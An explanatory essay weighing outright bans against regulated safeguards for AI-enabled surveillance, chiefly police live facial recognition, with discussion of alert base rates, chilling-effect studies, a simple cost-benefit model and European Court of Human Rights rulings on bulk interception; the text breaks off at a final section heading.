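# Banning AI surveillance outright or regulating it with safeguards

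## What is the difference between banning a surveillance power and regulating it?

Police forces, intelligence agencies, employers and companies all watch people, and the law can forbid a particular way of watching or allow it on conditions. A surveillance power is a legal or practical ability to collect, search or analyse information about people in order to watch them. Examples include tapping a phone, searching a database of driving-licence photographs, and reading the messages that staff send on a company laptop. In AI-enabled monitoring, software does the recognising, reading, linking or flagging that a person used to do.

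*Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) sets out three possible responses to police technology: trust the police to use it, ban it, or regulate it with rules, policies, audits and legal reform. In practice, trust tends to take the form of a policy that the police write for themselves, which can look a lot like regulation.

### What AI changes

The cost of surveillance used to limit it in ways that people now expect the law to. In 2012 the US Supreme Court held, in *United States v. Jones*, that police had carried out a constitutional "search" when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what such tracking costs.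 Following one person covertly on foot takes about five agents at roughly $50 an hour each, or $168,000 for 28 days around the clock. Soltani estimated that tracking by GPS device was 28 times cheaper than using officers, according to IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*. The paper proposes, as a rule of thumb for courts, that a new tracking technique costing a tenth as much as the old one or less violates an expectation of privacy that the higher cost had protected.

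Their calculations left out the cost of going through whatever the tracker collected, as they acknowledged, and AI reduces that cost. Ball (2026) recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the US National Security Agency collected far more data in the Snowden era than it could analyse. He thinks only policy and budgets now keep a government from carrying out pervasive surveillance.

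That is a polemicist's claim, but measurements support part of it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarized the posts of 338 Hacker News users as profiles, removed names and links, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator could need hours. Lermen and colleagues concede that these users were easier targets than someone who is careful, because they had all publicly linked their real identities. They also point out that a skilled investigator would have spotted the clues the agent used, so the agent's main effect was to make identification cheaper.

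The cost of surveillance has not fallen equally for every task. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimated the cost of analysing a month of video from 100 cameras, about what a small town might produce. Human annotators would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and even AI models remained too expensive at that scale for most organisations. But the AI estimate is for running large general models over all the footage, and such prices soon go out of date. Looking for known faces is a much narrower job, which London's Metropolitan Police usually does with cameras and computers that fit in a van (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*).

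### What a prohibition can look like

An outright ban forbids a practice with no exceptions and no balancing of interests, while a conditional ban allows it in listed cases. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date unless someone renews it. New York State, for example, suspended biometric technology in schools until 2022 while its education department studied the matter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector*, a policy brief from around 2021. Bans also vary in breadth. California, New Hampshire and Oregon banned face recognition on police body cameras but not other police uses of it.

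*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 127 prohibitions by target and by form, with a weaker category of "restriction" for rules that limit an activity without banning it.

A capability prohibition limits what a system can do, regardless of how it is used. For example, it might forbid anyone to build camera software that can pick a named person out of a crowd. A use prohibition would leave the software legal but forbid the police to run it on live street cameras. An outcome prohibition forbids a harmful result, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken match, regardless of design or intent. Inspectors can test for a capability before anyone switches the system on. To enforce a use prohibition, they have to catch someone using the system in a forbidden way. An outcome prohibition is enforced only after the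 harm has occurred, through incident reports and liability. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes.

Of the 39 absolute bans studied, 27 named no mechanism for detecting a breach, which weakens the case for seeing a ban as the strong option. Such bans are mostly found in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or embarrassment to bring violations to light. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory regimes that already have supervisors. A ban meant to be enforced therefore needs some of the same oversight as regulation, including someone who can inspect the cameras.

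The study covers just part of surveillance law. It looks at rules on general-purpose AI, many of them non-binding, and leaves out the United States, China, defence and national security. Only about a dozen of the prohibitions it includes concern surveillance.

### The safeguards, and what each one is for

Regulating a surveillance power means the law permits it but attaches conditions, called safeguards. Each safeguard addresses a particular way the power can go wrong.

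- Prior authorisation obliges an officer to persuade a judge, or someone else outside the investigation, before a search begins. It is there to stop searches on a hunch, which a later review would find only after the intrusion.
- Purpose limits tie a system to the reason for which somebody approved it. Without them a network bought to find missing children can end up chasing unpaid fines. The usual name for this is function creep.
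- Retention limits require deletion after a set period. Otherwise a harmless record of who walked past a camera turns, over the years, into a history of everyone's movements that a thief or a less scrupulous government can use.
- Logs record who searched for whom, when and why. They are aimed at the officer who looks up a former partner, and they do little if nobody reads them or if that officer can edit them.
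- Human review puts a trained person between the software's alert and any action, to catch mistaken matches. It fails when the reviewer gets into the habit of agreeing with the machine.
- Oversight gives an outside body the power to inspect, audit and object, so that an agency is not the only judge of its own conduct. The German Marshall Fund brief reports a common worry about US transparency laws of this type, which is that they depend on willing overseers and on local campaigners who keep up the pressure.
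- Remedies let the person on the wrong end of a search go to court or obtain compensation. Without them a breach costs the agency nothing.

Bans, like regulations, can provide legal remedies. Nine US jurisdictions had banned government use of face recognition outright when the brief appeared, and most of those laws gave injured people a right to sue or fixed damages.

### How a face search against a watchlist works

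Live facial recognition is a good test case because its workings are simple and one large police force publishes its results. The police load a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for. Software turns each photograph into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face. When someone walks past the camera, the software finds the face in the picture, makes a template of it, and compares it with every template on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score.

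The operators choose a threshold between 0 and 1. The system disregards any score below it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A score at or above the threshold produces an alert, and an officer compares the two faces. With a higher threshold, fewer innocent people trigger alerts, but the system misses more people who are on the list. The Metropolitan Police set the threshold at 0.64 and generally used watchlists of 17,000 to 19,000 people in the deployments recorded in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

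People often confuse the share of passers-by on the watchlist whom the system flags with the share of other passers-by whom it flags by mistake. An officer on the street needs a third figure, the chance that an alert is correct.

In a hypothetical station, a system scans 50,000 faces a day, 10 of which are on the watchlist. It detects 80% of those 10 and raises 1 false alert for every 1,000 other faces.

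| False alerts | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 faces | 8 | about 50 | 8 ÷ 58, about 14% |
| 1 per 10,000 faces | 8 | about 5 | 8 ÷ 13, about 62% |

A system that correctly clears 99.9% of innocent passers-by is therefore wrong in six alerts out of seven. Innocent faces outnumber listed ones by about 5,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones.

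Real systems can do much better than either row. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. At that rate, the invented station would have about one false alert a week, and about 98% of its alerts would be right. On 23 July 2026 the force scanned an estimated 50,465 faces at Oxford Circus, close to the size of the invented crowd, and recorded none of its 12 alerts as false. A 2025 Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead did use the rate of 1 in 1,000 as its target, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, but it produced no incorrect alerts in about 7,500 faces.

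The number of people in the crowd who are on the watchlist matters just as much. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got only one alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), in which the campaign group repeats a newspaper story. That alert was false, even though the error rate per face was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's.

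The Metropolitan Police's deployment record doesn't count people on the watchlist who walked past undetected, so nobody can use it to check the 80% figure. Errors may also affect some ethnic groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in the force's 2025 report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, and ten cases are too few to settle whether the bias is real.

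### What accuracy leaves untouched

If engineers fixed every error, the system would catch all ten people on the list and never flag anyone else. That would answer the objection about errors, but the cameras would still make templates of 49,990 other people's faces to find those ten, and the operators could put ten different people on the list the next day.

If the system also stores each template with a time and place, an officer can search past records and learn where anyone has been. Greater accuracy makes this worse for the person being watched, because fewer false matches make the record of their movements more reliable. A perfectly accurate system would give police the kind of month-long record that the government got from the GPS tracker in *Jones*, but for everyone at once. A police force that responds to concerns about tracking by citing its false-alert rate therefore doesn't address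 them.

### One camera network under four regimes

In a hypothetical city, street cameras can both match live faces against a watchlist and search stored footage for a face. One afternoon, an officer wants to find a child abducted an hour ago, find a man wanted for burglary, and learn who attended a demonstration last Saturday.

Under an outright ban, she may not run any of these searches, including the one for the child. She may still look through the footage herself, circulate a still picture or ask witnesses. Whether she may ask someone else to do the matching depends on how the law is written. San Francisco's 2019 law, often called the first such ban, had exemptions and did not stop police from receiving results from private companies or sending the analysis to another jurisdiction. According to the German Marshall Fund, Boston's 2020 ban also prohibited city officials from obtaining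 face recognition through a third party.

A conditional ban allows surveillance only for purposes on a list. If the list includes abducted children and threats to life, a police officer may search for an abducted child. She may not search for a burglar, and no judge can approve it however strong her evidence, because burglary isn't on the list. She may not scan a demonstration either. The EU's rule on live face recognition by police is a ban of this kind. People who want such a rule to allow more will seek changes to its wording. If "threats to life" became "serious crime", the officer might well be allowed to search for the burglar.

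A warrant rule doesn't exclude any type of case in advance, but the officer must convince a judge each time. The child's case is easy, and many warrant systems let police act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. She will probably get a warrant for the burglar too, if she can show good grounds for looking for him. For the demonstration, she might get a warrant to identify someone filmed smashing a window, but a careful judge would refuse her the names of everyone present. British Columbia's privacy commissioner similarly decided in 2012 that police needed a court order before using an insurer's face recognition system to identify rioters. But a warrant for a live search names one man, and the cameras must scan everyone on the street to find him, so the rule restrains the officer much more than it restrains the camera network.

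If there is only internal policy, she consults her force's manual, which may permit all three searches. If it forbids the one about the demonstration, her chief can amend it next week without a legislative vote, and an officer who ignores it may face only internal discipline. Britain is close to this model, although data protection law applies to the whole process, including watchlists. British Transport Police (2026) has a 46-page document for its pilot, with separate assessments of equality and data protection. The Metropolitan Police's use has survived a court challenge, and the force stresses in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every alert. Yet Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* found no law specifying which technology or threshold forces should use. The Metropolitan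 Police set its cameras' threshold at 0.6 in 2024–25 and at 0.64 in 2026. If Liberty Investigates is right about the law, no rule on thresholds required that change or would have stopped the force from lowering the threshold instead.

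## Why ban a power outright, and why not?

If a police force can lower the threshold on its own cameras, as London's apparently can, that protection lasts only as long as the force wants it to. Many campaigners for outright bans start from this worry. Brian Hofer, a lawyer who helped write San Francisco's ban, told VentureBeat in 2019 that face recognition would surely help catch some kidnappers and murderers. He still opposed it, because "once you get that door open, it's going to spread."

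### Safeguards that erode

American driving licences are a good example of the function creep Hofer described. States photograph drivers to show who may drive, but by 2019 police in at least 32 states could search those photographs by face, Clare Garvie of Georgetown University told VentureBeat. Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that US immigration agents are pulling health records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

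In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), the philosopher Selinger and the law professor Hartzog explain why face searches are easier to extend than fingerprint searches. A camera can capture many faces at once from far away, and anyone who covers their face to avoid it looks suspicious. When they wrote, the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint records. Selinger and Hartzog expect better accuracy to make the problem worse, because officials would find a reliable tool irresistible.

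Allowing police to search for a kidnapped child could make it more likely that they will be allowed to search a demonstration, even though anyone can tell the two apart. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) offers several explanations, and the simplest concerns money. In Volokh's example, a city has no street cameras. Some voters want none, some want cameras without face recognition, and most want cameras with it. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% will vote no as long as the city still has to pay for them.

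| What voters want | Share of voters | Vote to install plain cameras | Later vote to add face recognition at no extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras without face recognition | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% |

The city installs plain cameras with 56% of the vote and adds face recognition a few years later with 60%. Proposed together at the start, the two would have won only 42%. The second vote passed because the city had already paid for the cameras, though nobody had changed their mind about privacy. People who wanted only plain cameras had helped bring about the face recognition they opposed. Attitudes can also shift, according to Volokh. Some voters take a law's existence as evidence that it is acceptable, and others ignore each change because it looks too small to fight over.

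Volokh takes no side on cameras, and he doesn't think the risk of a slippery slope can always decide the matter, since every search power is a first step toward something. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on rules and slippery slopes, likewise claims only that one step makes the next more likely. Volokh's remedy also weakens the case for banning the whole system. If a constitution firmly rules out face recognition, people who like plain cameras can vote for them without worrying that face recognition will follow. A city could get some of the same protection by buying cameras that won't work with the software. On this reasoning, a legislature should ban the step it fears and can still allow the earlier one.

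That works well for a city deciding whether to buy cameras, but less well where the cameras and photograph databases already exist, because a forbidden face search there costs little more than a permitted one.

### Deterring people who have done nothing wrong

Surveillance could do harm even if no official abused it, because people may avoid lawful activities when they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition error and held him for almost 30 hours. He later wrote, in a passage that Selinger and Hartzog quote, that even if the software were accurate, he wouldn't want his daughters to find police at their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest. Zalnieriute (2024) applies the same concern to the right of peaceful assembly, and Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use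 of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) predicted that the London deployment would discourage many people from expressing their views.

American judges have been hard to persuade. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's files on civilians because the plaintiffs had shown only a "subjective" chill. Proving a chilling effect would require counting the things people didn't do, and Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who wrote an early and influential account of such effects, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable."

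Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found a way to count some of them. In June 2013 the press reported Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet. Penney took 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, which he had matched to keywords in a Department of Homeland Security document. He added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

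views = b₀ + b₁ × (month) + b₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + b₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here b₁ is the trend before the disclosures, b₂ is any sudden jump or drop, and b₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The drop was estimated at 995,085 views, about a third of the May 2013 total.

Snowden's revelations account for only part of that drop. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, which distorted both trend lines. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time, which leaves about 10 percentage points that fear of surveillance could explain.

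As a further check, Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with a group about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to fear opening. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views and the comparison group about 19%. He calls the second drop statistically insignificant, although his own appendix gives it a p-value of 0.01, which researchers would normally count as significant. His better evidence is an analysis in the same appendix that corrects for similarity between neighbouring months. With that correction, the comparison group's drop disappears, while the drop in the sensitive articles stays nearly as large.

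He had no true control group, could not see which countries the readers were in, and could not tell whether they had found the same material elsewhere. He also asked a panel of internet users how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly closer to unlikely than likely. The study measures how people reacted to a month of headlines, which may differ from how they behave after years of living with cameras.

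Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches around the time of the same disclosures and found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%, according to Penney. Their result is in the same direction, but both studies depend on a single event.

Some evidence on face recognition itself comes from China. Researchers used image-recognition software to locate cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures, then compared the results with records of 136,330 protests and of which cities had bought face recognition. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. But the researchers think face recognition helps the authorities find organisers before a protest can grow, so arrests may explain the difference as much as fear does. Cities that buy face recognition may also police protests harder in other ways.

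So some deterrence seems likely, though its size under any given set of safeguards is unknown. A defender of safeguards can reply that people react to what they believe, so a well-publicised rule against scanning demonstrations should reassure them. But people would have to trust the rule, and someone deciding whether to march can't see what the software is doing.

### Overseers who go along

An overseer is captured when it starts to share the outlook of the agency it is supposed to check. This can happen without corruption, for example when the overseer depends on the agency for its information, or when a judge spends years deciding warrant applications and hears only from the police.

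Chatham House, a think tank on international affairs, cites Brazil as a warning to Latin American countries that are considering face recognition. Experts have praised Brazil's 1996 wiretapping law for meeting international standards, yet the authorities approved 21,925 phone taps during the protests against the 2014 football World Cup. Europe also has trouble with its safeguards. A study for EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described countries' implementation of the EU's data protection rules for police as still "fragmented and insufficient."

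Both examples show that a well-written safeguard can be weak in practice, which is enough for the argument, but neither proves capture. Judges may have approved so many requests because they had too little time, or even because the police had good grounds, and implementation may have been patchy because money was short.

A ban is easier to enforce than a warrant system, although its enforcers can be just as weak. An inspector enforcing a ban only has to check whether the police have the software and are using it. Under a warrant system, someone has to judge whether each search was justified, usually based on the account of the officer who requested it. Chatham House accepts that fragile institutions strengthen the case for a ban, but still concludes that some safeguards are better than none.

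### Intrusions that no benefit would justify

All these arguments rest on predictions, and better institutions or better evidence could weaken them. In 2026, Bouchagiar, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a case for bans that doesn't depend on the predictions coming true.

Bouchagiar considers AI that police could use to infer a person's emotions from signs no human observer can see, including emotions the person isn't yet conscious of. He accepts that such inferences can count as sensitive personal data, but thinks this protects people too little, because the law lets authorities process even sensitive data on grounds such as the public interest. He would forbid police to use the technology at all and forbid courts to admit its results as evidence. He wants both bans to rest on a human right to "opacity", a sphere of inner life that the state may not enter, regardless of what the technology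 can do or how the public might gain. EU law already has a related idea, the "essence" of a right, which is the core that no public interest can justify taking away.

One reply is that the software may not work. The European Parliament had proposed an unconditional ban on emotion inference by police partly because it doubted the science, and lawmakers can ban a useless tool without creating a new right. The right to opacity therefore matters most if the software does work. Someone will then raise the case of a suspect who knows where a bomb is, and Bouchagiar has to answer that the police may not use the software even then. His answer is consistent, but many people will find it hard to accept.

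It is also hard to say where the protected sphere begins. Bouchagiar draws the line at what humans can't perceive, because officers have always read faces and listened for a nervous voice. But a blood test also reveals things no officer can see, and few people think a drink-driving test invades a driver's inner life. So invisibility can't be the whole reason for protecting hidden emotions. The difference must be that they are part of someone's mind. Visible emotions are too, so Bouchagiar has to explain why an officer may read those.

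### What an outright ban costs

The Home Office credits live facial recognition in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes including rape, domestic abuse and burglary, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Under a ban, police would have had to find these people some other way or leave them at large. When San Francisco passed its ban, Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, compared the city to Cuba, where people keep driving 1950s cars because they can't get newer ones. He thinks oversight and guidance can address the legitimate worries about surveillance.

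The Home Office's figure doesn't show how many of those people officers would have caught anyway, or how many faces police scanned to catch them. Statewatch reports that Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one for every 19,000 faces. Whether that is a good rate depends on how much it matters to scan an innocent person, and the two sides disagree about that.

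A ban can also cover too much. As San Francisco prepared to vote, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that "facial recognition" covers many systems, including ones that improve security at banks or help blind people. It proposed five conditions for police use:

- Police may search for a face during an investigation but may not identify people live.
- The database holds only people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes, plus missing people whose relatives or guardians have supplied their details.
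- Anyone can inspect the source code and the data that went into building the system.
- Police tell the local community first and leave ample time for comment.
- Police wait until they can show a confidence threshold of at least 95% across groups of different sex, race and age.

The first condition is an outright ban on one use. The author admits that the five conditions together might leave police with almost no face recognition, or none, and accepts San Francisco's ban until better policies exist. In practice, this is very close to what Selinger and Hartzog want. They disagree about whether the rules could ever be good enough. Unlike the Cato author, Selinger and Hartzog can imagine no future in which society is better off with the technology.

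A more practical objection is that agencies can work around a ban. San Francisco's, for example, left room for using results from private companies. When IBM left the face recognition business in 2020 and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police, Clearview AI was willing to take their place, according to Selinger and Hartzog. It had already collected three billion faces from the internet. Better drafting can close some of these loopholes, as Boston's rule on third parties did, and officers can dodge a warrant requirement by similar means. But workarounds are harder to detect under a ban, because an agency that officially has no system keeps no logs. Under regulation, an officer who goes outside the system leaves a gap in the logs that an auditor might notice.

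A ban may also end, either because the legislature repeals it or because it was temporary and lapses, as California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras did. If the legislature relied on the ban alone, the police then have the power with no warrant procedure or inspector in place. Supporters of bans could easily meet this objection by writing safeguards into the same law, to take effect on the day the ban ends. Some may hesitate to do so because, through the mechanism Volokh describes, having rules ready could make repeal look less alarming and so more likely.

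### The moratorium as a third position

In 2016 Garvie and her colleagues at Georgetown thought that regulation could make face recognition beneficial. By 2019 police were still using it without rules, and her team had learned that New York's officers searched with altered images and photographs of celebrities who resembled a suspect. She told VentureBeat that she now wanted a nationwide moratorium. She would require accuracy and bias tests, strong court oversight, public reports and minimum standards for photographs before it was lifted. She would permanently ban live scanning and searches of driving-licence photographs.

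Others who support a moratorium hope for a different outcome. Mutale Nkonde, then at the Data & Society Research Institute, told VentureBeat that the extra testing would create a legal argument for a ban. Chatham House suggests that Latin American governments pause use of the technology while they build safeguards, then allow it only for serious crimes and life-threatening emergencies. It also reports European campaigners' objection that better accuracy won't restore anonymity in public and that safeguards would normalize some mass surveillance.

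This breadth of support makes a moratorium easier to pass than a ban, but a moratorium postpones the argument. The side that benefits from inaction then has the advantage, and the moratorium's terms determine which side that is. If it expires on a set date, police gain the power whether or not anyone has done the tests. If it lasts until the legislature adopts standards, opponents can keep it in place by blocking the standards, so it works much like a ban.

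### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have a more general version of this debate, about whether to write laws as rules or as standards. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this before anyone drives if they set a rule, such as a speed limit of 50, but a court does much of it afterwards if they set a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

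Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule applies even where it defeats its own purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep the peace also turns away quiet dogs. Schauer thought there could still be good reason to accept such mistakes, because a rule takes the decision away from people who might judge individual cases badly. If an outright ban on AI surveillance stops an officer from using it to search for an abducted child, that is a mistake of this kind. Supporters of the ban accept it because they don't trust whoever would decide what counts as an emergency.

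Managed safeguards can contain both rules, such as "delete the footage after 30 days", and standards, such as "search only where necessary and proportionate". A legislature that distrusts its police but wants to keep some searches can therefore replace standards with rules without imposing a ban.

Volokh, in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, gives another reason to ban a power outright. A test that depends heavily on the facts of each case is hard to apply and easy to get wrong, and people tire of it. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of giving up on obscenity law, partly because the test was so hard to administer. Courts could likewise tire of a proportionality test for face searches, and a busy court might start approving nearly every request.

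### Putting numbers on the choice

A small model shows how these considerations trade off. Let B be the yearly benefit of a surveillance power, C the yearly cost of the safeguards, and H the harm of one serious abuse, such as a government using the cameras to round up its opponents. Let p be the chance of such an abuse in a given year under safeguards. Under a ban the chance is e, which is above zero because officials can break or evade a ban. Regulation is then worth B − C − pH a year, and the ban is worth −eH. The ban is better when

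p > e + (B − C) ÷ H

With B = 10, C = 1, H = 200 and e = 1%, the break-even point is 1% + 9 ÷ 200, or 5.5%.

| Yearly chance of abuse under safeguards | Value of regulation | Value of the ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 | −2 | Regulation |
| 6% | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 | −2 | Ban |

Changing the estimated chance of serious abuse by one percentage point reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. Yearly figures also make the danger look small. A 5% risk each year becomes a 64% risk over 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the years are independent. Under the ban, the 20-year risk is 18%.

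The model treats p as fixed, but function creep would make it rise. If p starts at 3% and climbs by half a point a year, regulation is the better choice at first and the worse one from the seventh year. Workarounds raise e, and when e is 3%, the break-even point rises to 7.5%. The formula leaves out chilling effects because they happen every year whether or not anyone abuses the system. If their harm is 2 a year, the break-even point falls to 4.5%, and the ban is the better choice even when p is 5%.

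Safeguards also vary in quality. With H at 200, each percentage point of p adds 2 to the expected yearly harm, so an inspector who costs 2 a year is worth hiring if they cut the risk by more than one point. The model leaves out what a legislature might learn during a moratorium. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the people who gain from fewer burglaries may not be the people a hostile government would look for. Its most serious weakness may be its treatment of H, because a government that used surveillance to stay in power could abolish the safeguards or the ban, and the mistake might then never be corrected.

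Someone with an absolute view, such as Bouchagiar's on the inner life, rejects this calculation. Under the formula, a large enough benefit can justify anything. With B at 100, for example, regulation scores higher than a ban until the yearly chance of serious abuse passes 50%. Making H infinite doesn't help, because both options are then worth minus infinity whenever e is above zero and can't be compared. The formula also counts only the abuse of a power as a serious wrong. Bouchagiar holds that the state does wrong as soon as it reads a person's unconscious emotions, even if the officer has a warrant and follows every safeguard, so a better estimate of p would not change his mind.

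## Do courts hold any surveillance unlawful whatever the safeguards?

Bouchagiar wants a right that no warrant can override. European human rights law already contains a few such rights, but privacy isn't among them. That largely explains why judges who rule against a surveillance system usually tell the government to improve it rather than stop using it.

### Why privacy is not like freedom from torture

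The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against them. Article 3 of the Convention forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Lawyers call this protection absolute because it has no exceptions and governments may not suspend it even in wartime.

In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the court considered an unusually sympathetic case for an exception. A man had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy in Frankfurt and wouldn't reveal where the boy was. A senior police officer thought the child might still be alive and had a subordinate threaten the kidnapper with severe pain. The kidnapper talked within about ten minutes, but the boy was already dead. The judges accepted that the police had wanted to save a life but still found a violation of Article 3.

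Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, but the right is qualified. Public authorities may interfere with it if the interference is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security and preventing crime. Under Article 3, the boy's life could not justify what the Frankfurt police did, but it would have been their best argument under Article 8 if they had tapped the kidnapper's phone.

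Secrecy also leads judges to focus on safeguards. People rarely know that an agency has watched them, so courts often have no particular search to examine and review the legislation instead. The Strasbourg judges consider together whether the law is clear enough and whether the surveillance is necessary, and they decide both largely by looking for protections against abuse. They therefore focus less on whether the state should have the power at all than on how well the state has regulated it. A government that loses can pass a law with better safeguards and continue the surveillance.

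### Bulk interception and the Big Brother Watch case

After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others brought three complaints against the United Kingdom, which seventeen judges decided in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The applicants challenged the bulk interception of internet traffic, the use of material from foreign intelligence services, and the collection of communications data from phone and internet companies. Communications data records who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content.

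Bulk interception has the same structure as a live face search. An agency first chooses which channels on the international cables to tap. The British agency GCHQ picked those most likely to carry foreign communications of interest, and apparently intercepted everything that flowed through them. Computers then compared the traffic with "selectors", including strong selectors, such as email addresses, that each point to one person. Analysts could examine only communications that matched a strong selector or a more complex query.

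The court held that Article 8 doesn't prohibit this. States face threats from international networks that use the internet and know how to avoid detection, and bulk interception can reach people abroad whom the state has no other way to monitor. The judges therefore left the decision to run such a system to each government, but insisted on what they called "end-to-end safeguards":

- Before interception starts, a body independent of the government approves it. It need not be a court, but it must know the purpose and the likely routes, and the approval must identify the types of selector.
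- Before analysts use a strong selector linked to an identifiable person, they record why it is necessary and proportionate, and someone else in the agency checks their reasons.
- During the operation, an independent supervisor can examine every stage, including storage, sharing and deletion, using detailed records that the agency keeps.
- Afterwards, anyone who suspects interception can complain to an independent body with power to make binding decisions, even if nobody has notified them.

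The judges applied the same safeguards to communications data, because someone's contacts and movements can reveal as much as their messages. They also dropped some protections required when police tap one person's phone. The law does not have to list the offences that justify interception or the categories of people it may affect, and the agency does not need reasonable suspicion of any particular person.

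All 17 judges found that Britain's bulk interception system had violated Article 8 because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications didn't identify categories of selectors, and nobody had to authorise strong selectors in advance. But Voorhoof (2021) noted in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber)* that the court didn't examine the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. That Act had replaced the system and already required a judicial commissioner to approve bulk warrants. The ruling left the British government free to continue bulk interception.

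### The judges who objected

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Britain had broken the Convention but thought his colleagues had conceded far too much. He objected that they required neither defined offences nor reasonable suspicion. They accepted that agencies couldn't practically get advance approval for every selector, but he thought approval systems could work at that scale and that large-scale intrusions needed safeguards to match. He summarised the British government's case as "trust us". According to The Independent's *Judge warns of electronic 'Big Brother' across Europe*, he called non-targeted interception ineffective and pointed out that only seven European states practised it.

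His opinion ends by warning that the court had "just opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe." Yet even he set out a stricter system for bulk interception, so he and the majority disagreed about what conditions it should meet.

Four more judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021), dissented only from the court's approval of the rules on intercepted material that Britain requested from foreign services. They and Pinto de Albuquerque lost that vote 12 to 5, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Their worry is understandable, because an agency that can get messages from an ally has less need to intercept them under its own country's rules.

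Academic critics assessed the ruling in much the same way. Watt (2021), in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance*, credits the court with new procedural safeguards but faults it for condoning mass surveillance as a way of fighting crime and terrorism. *Not So Grand* (2021) describes the ruling as a retreat from *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), where the court unanimously called for stronger safeguards because states could now build detailed profiles of people's intimate lives.

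Another passage in the separate opinions warns that constant surveillance compromises people's "inner freedom", on which freedom of thought and religion depend. This could lead to a firmer rule than Article 8 allows, because Article 9 of the Convention lets states restrict how people manifest their beliefs but not thought itself. Someone who wanted courts to forbid Bouchagiar's emotion-reading software could begin with this argument, though the court's main surveillance rulings have rested on privacy and expression.

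### A protester's face and a messaging app's keys

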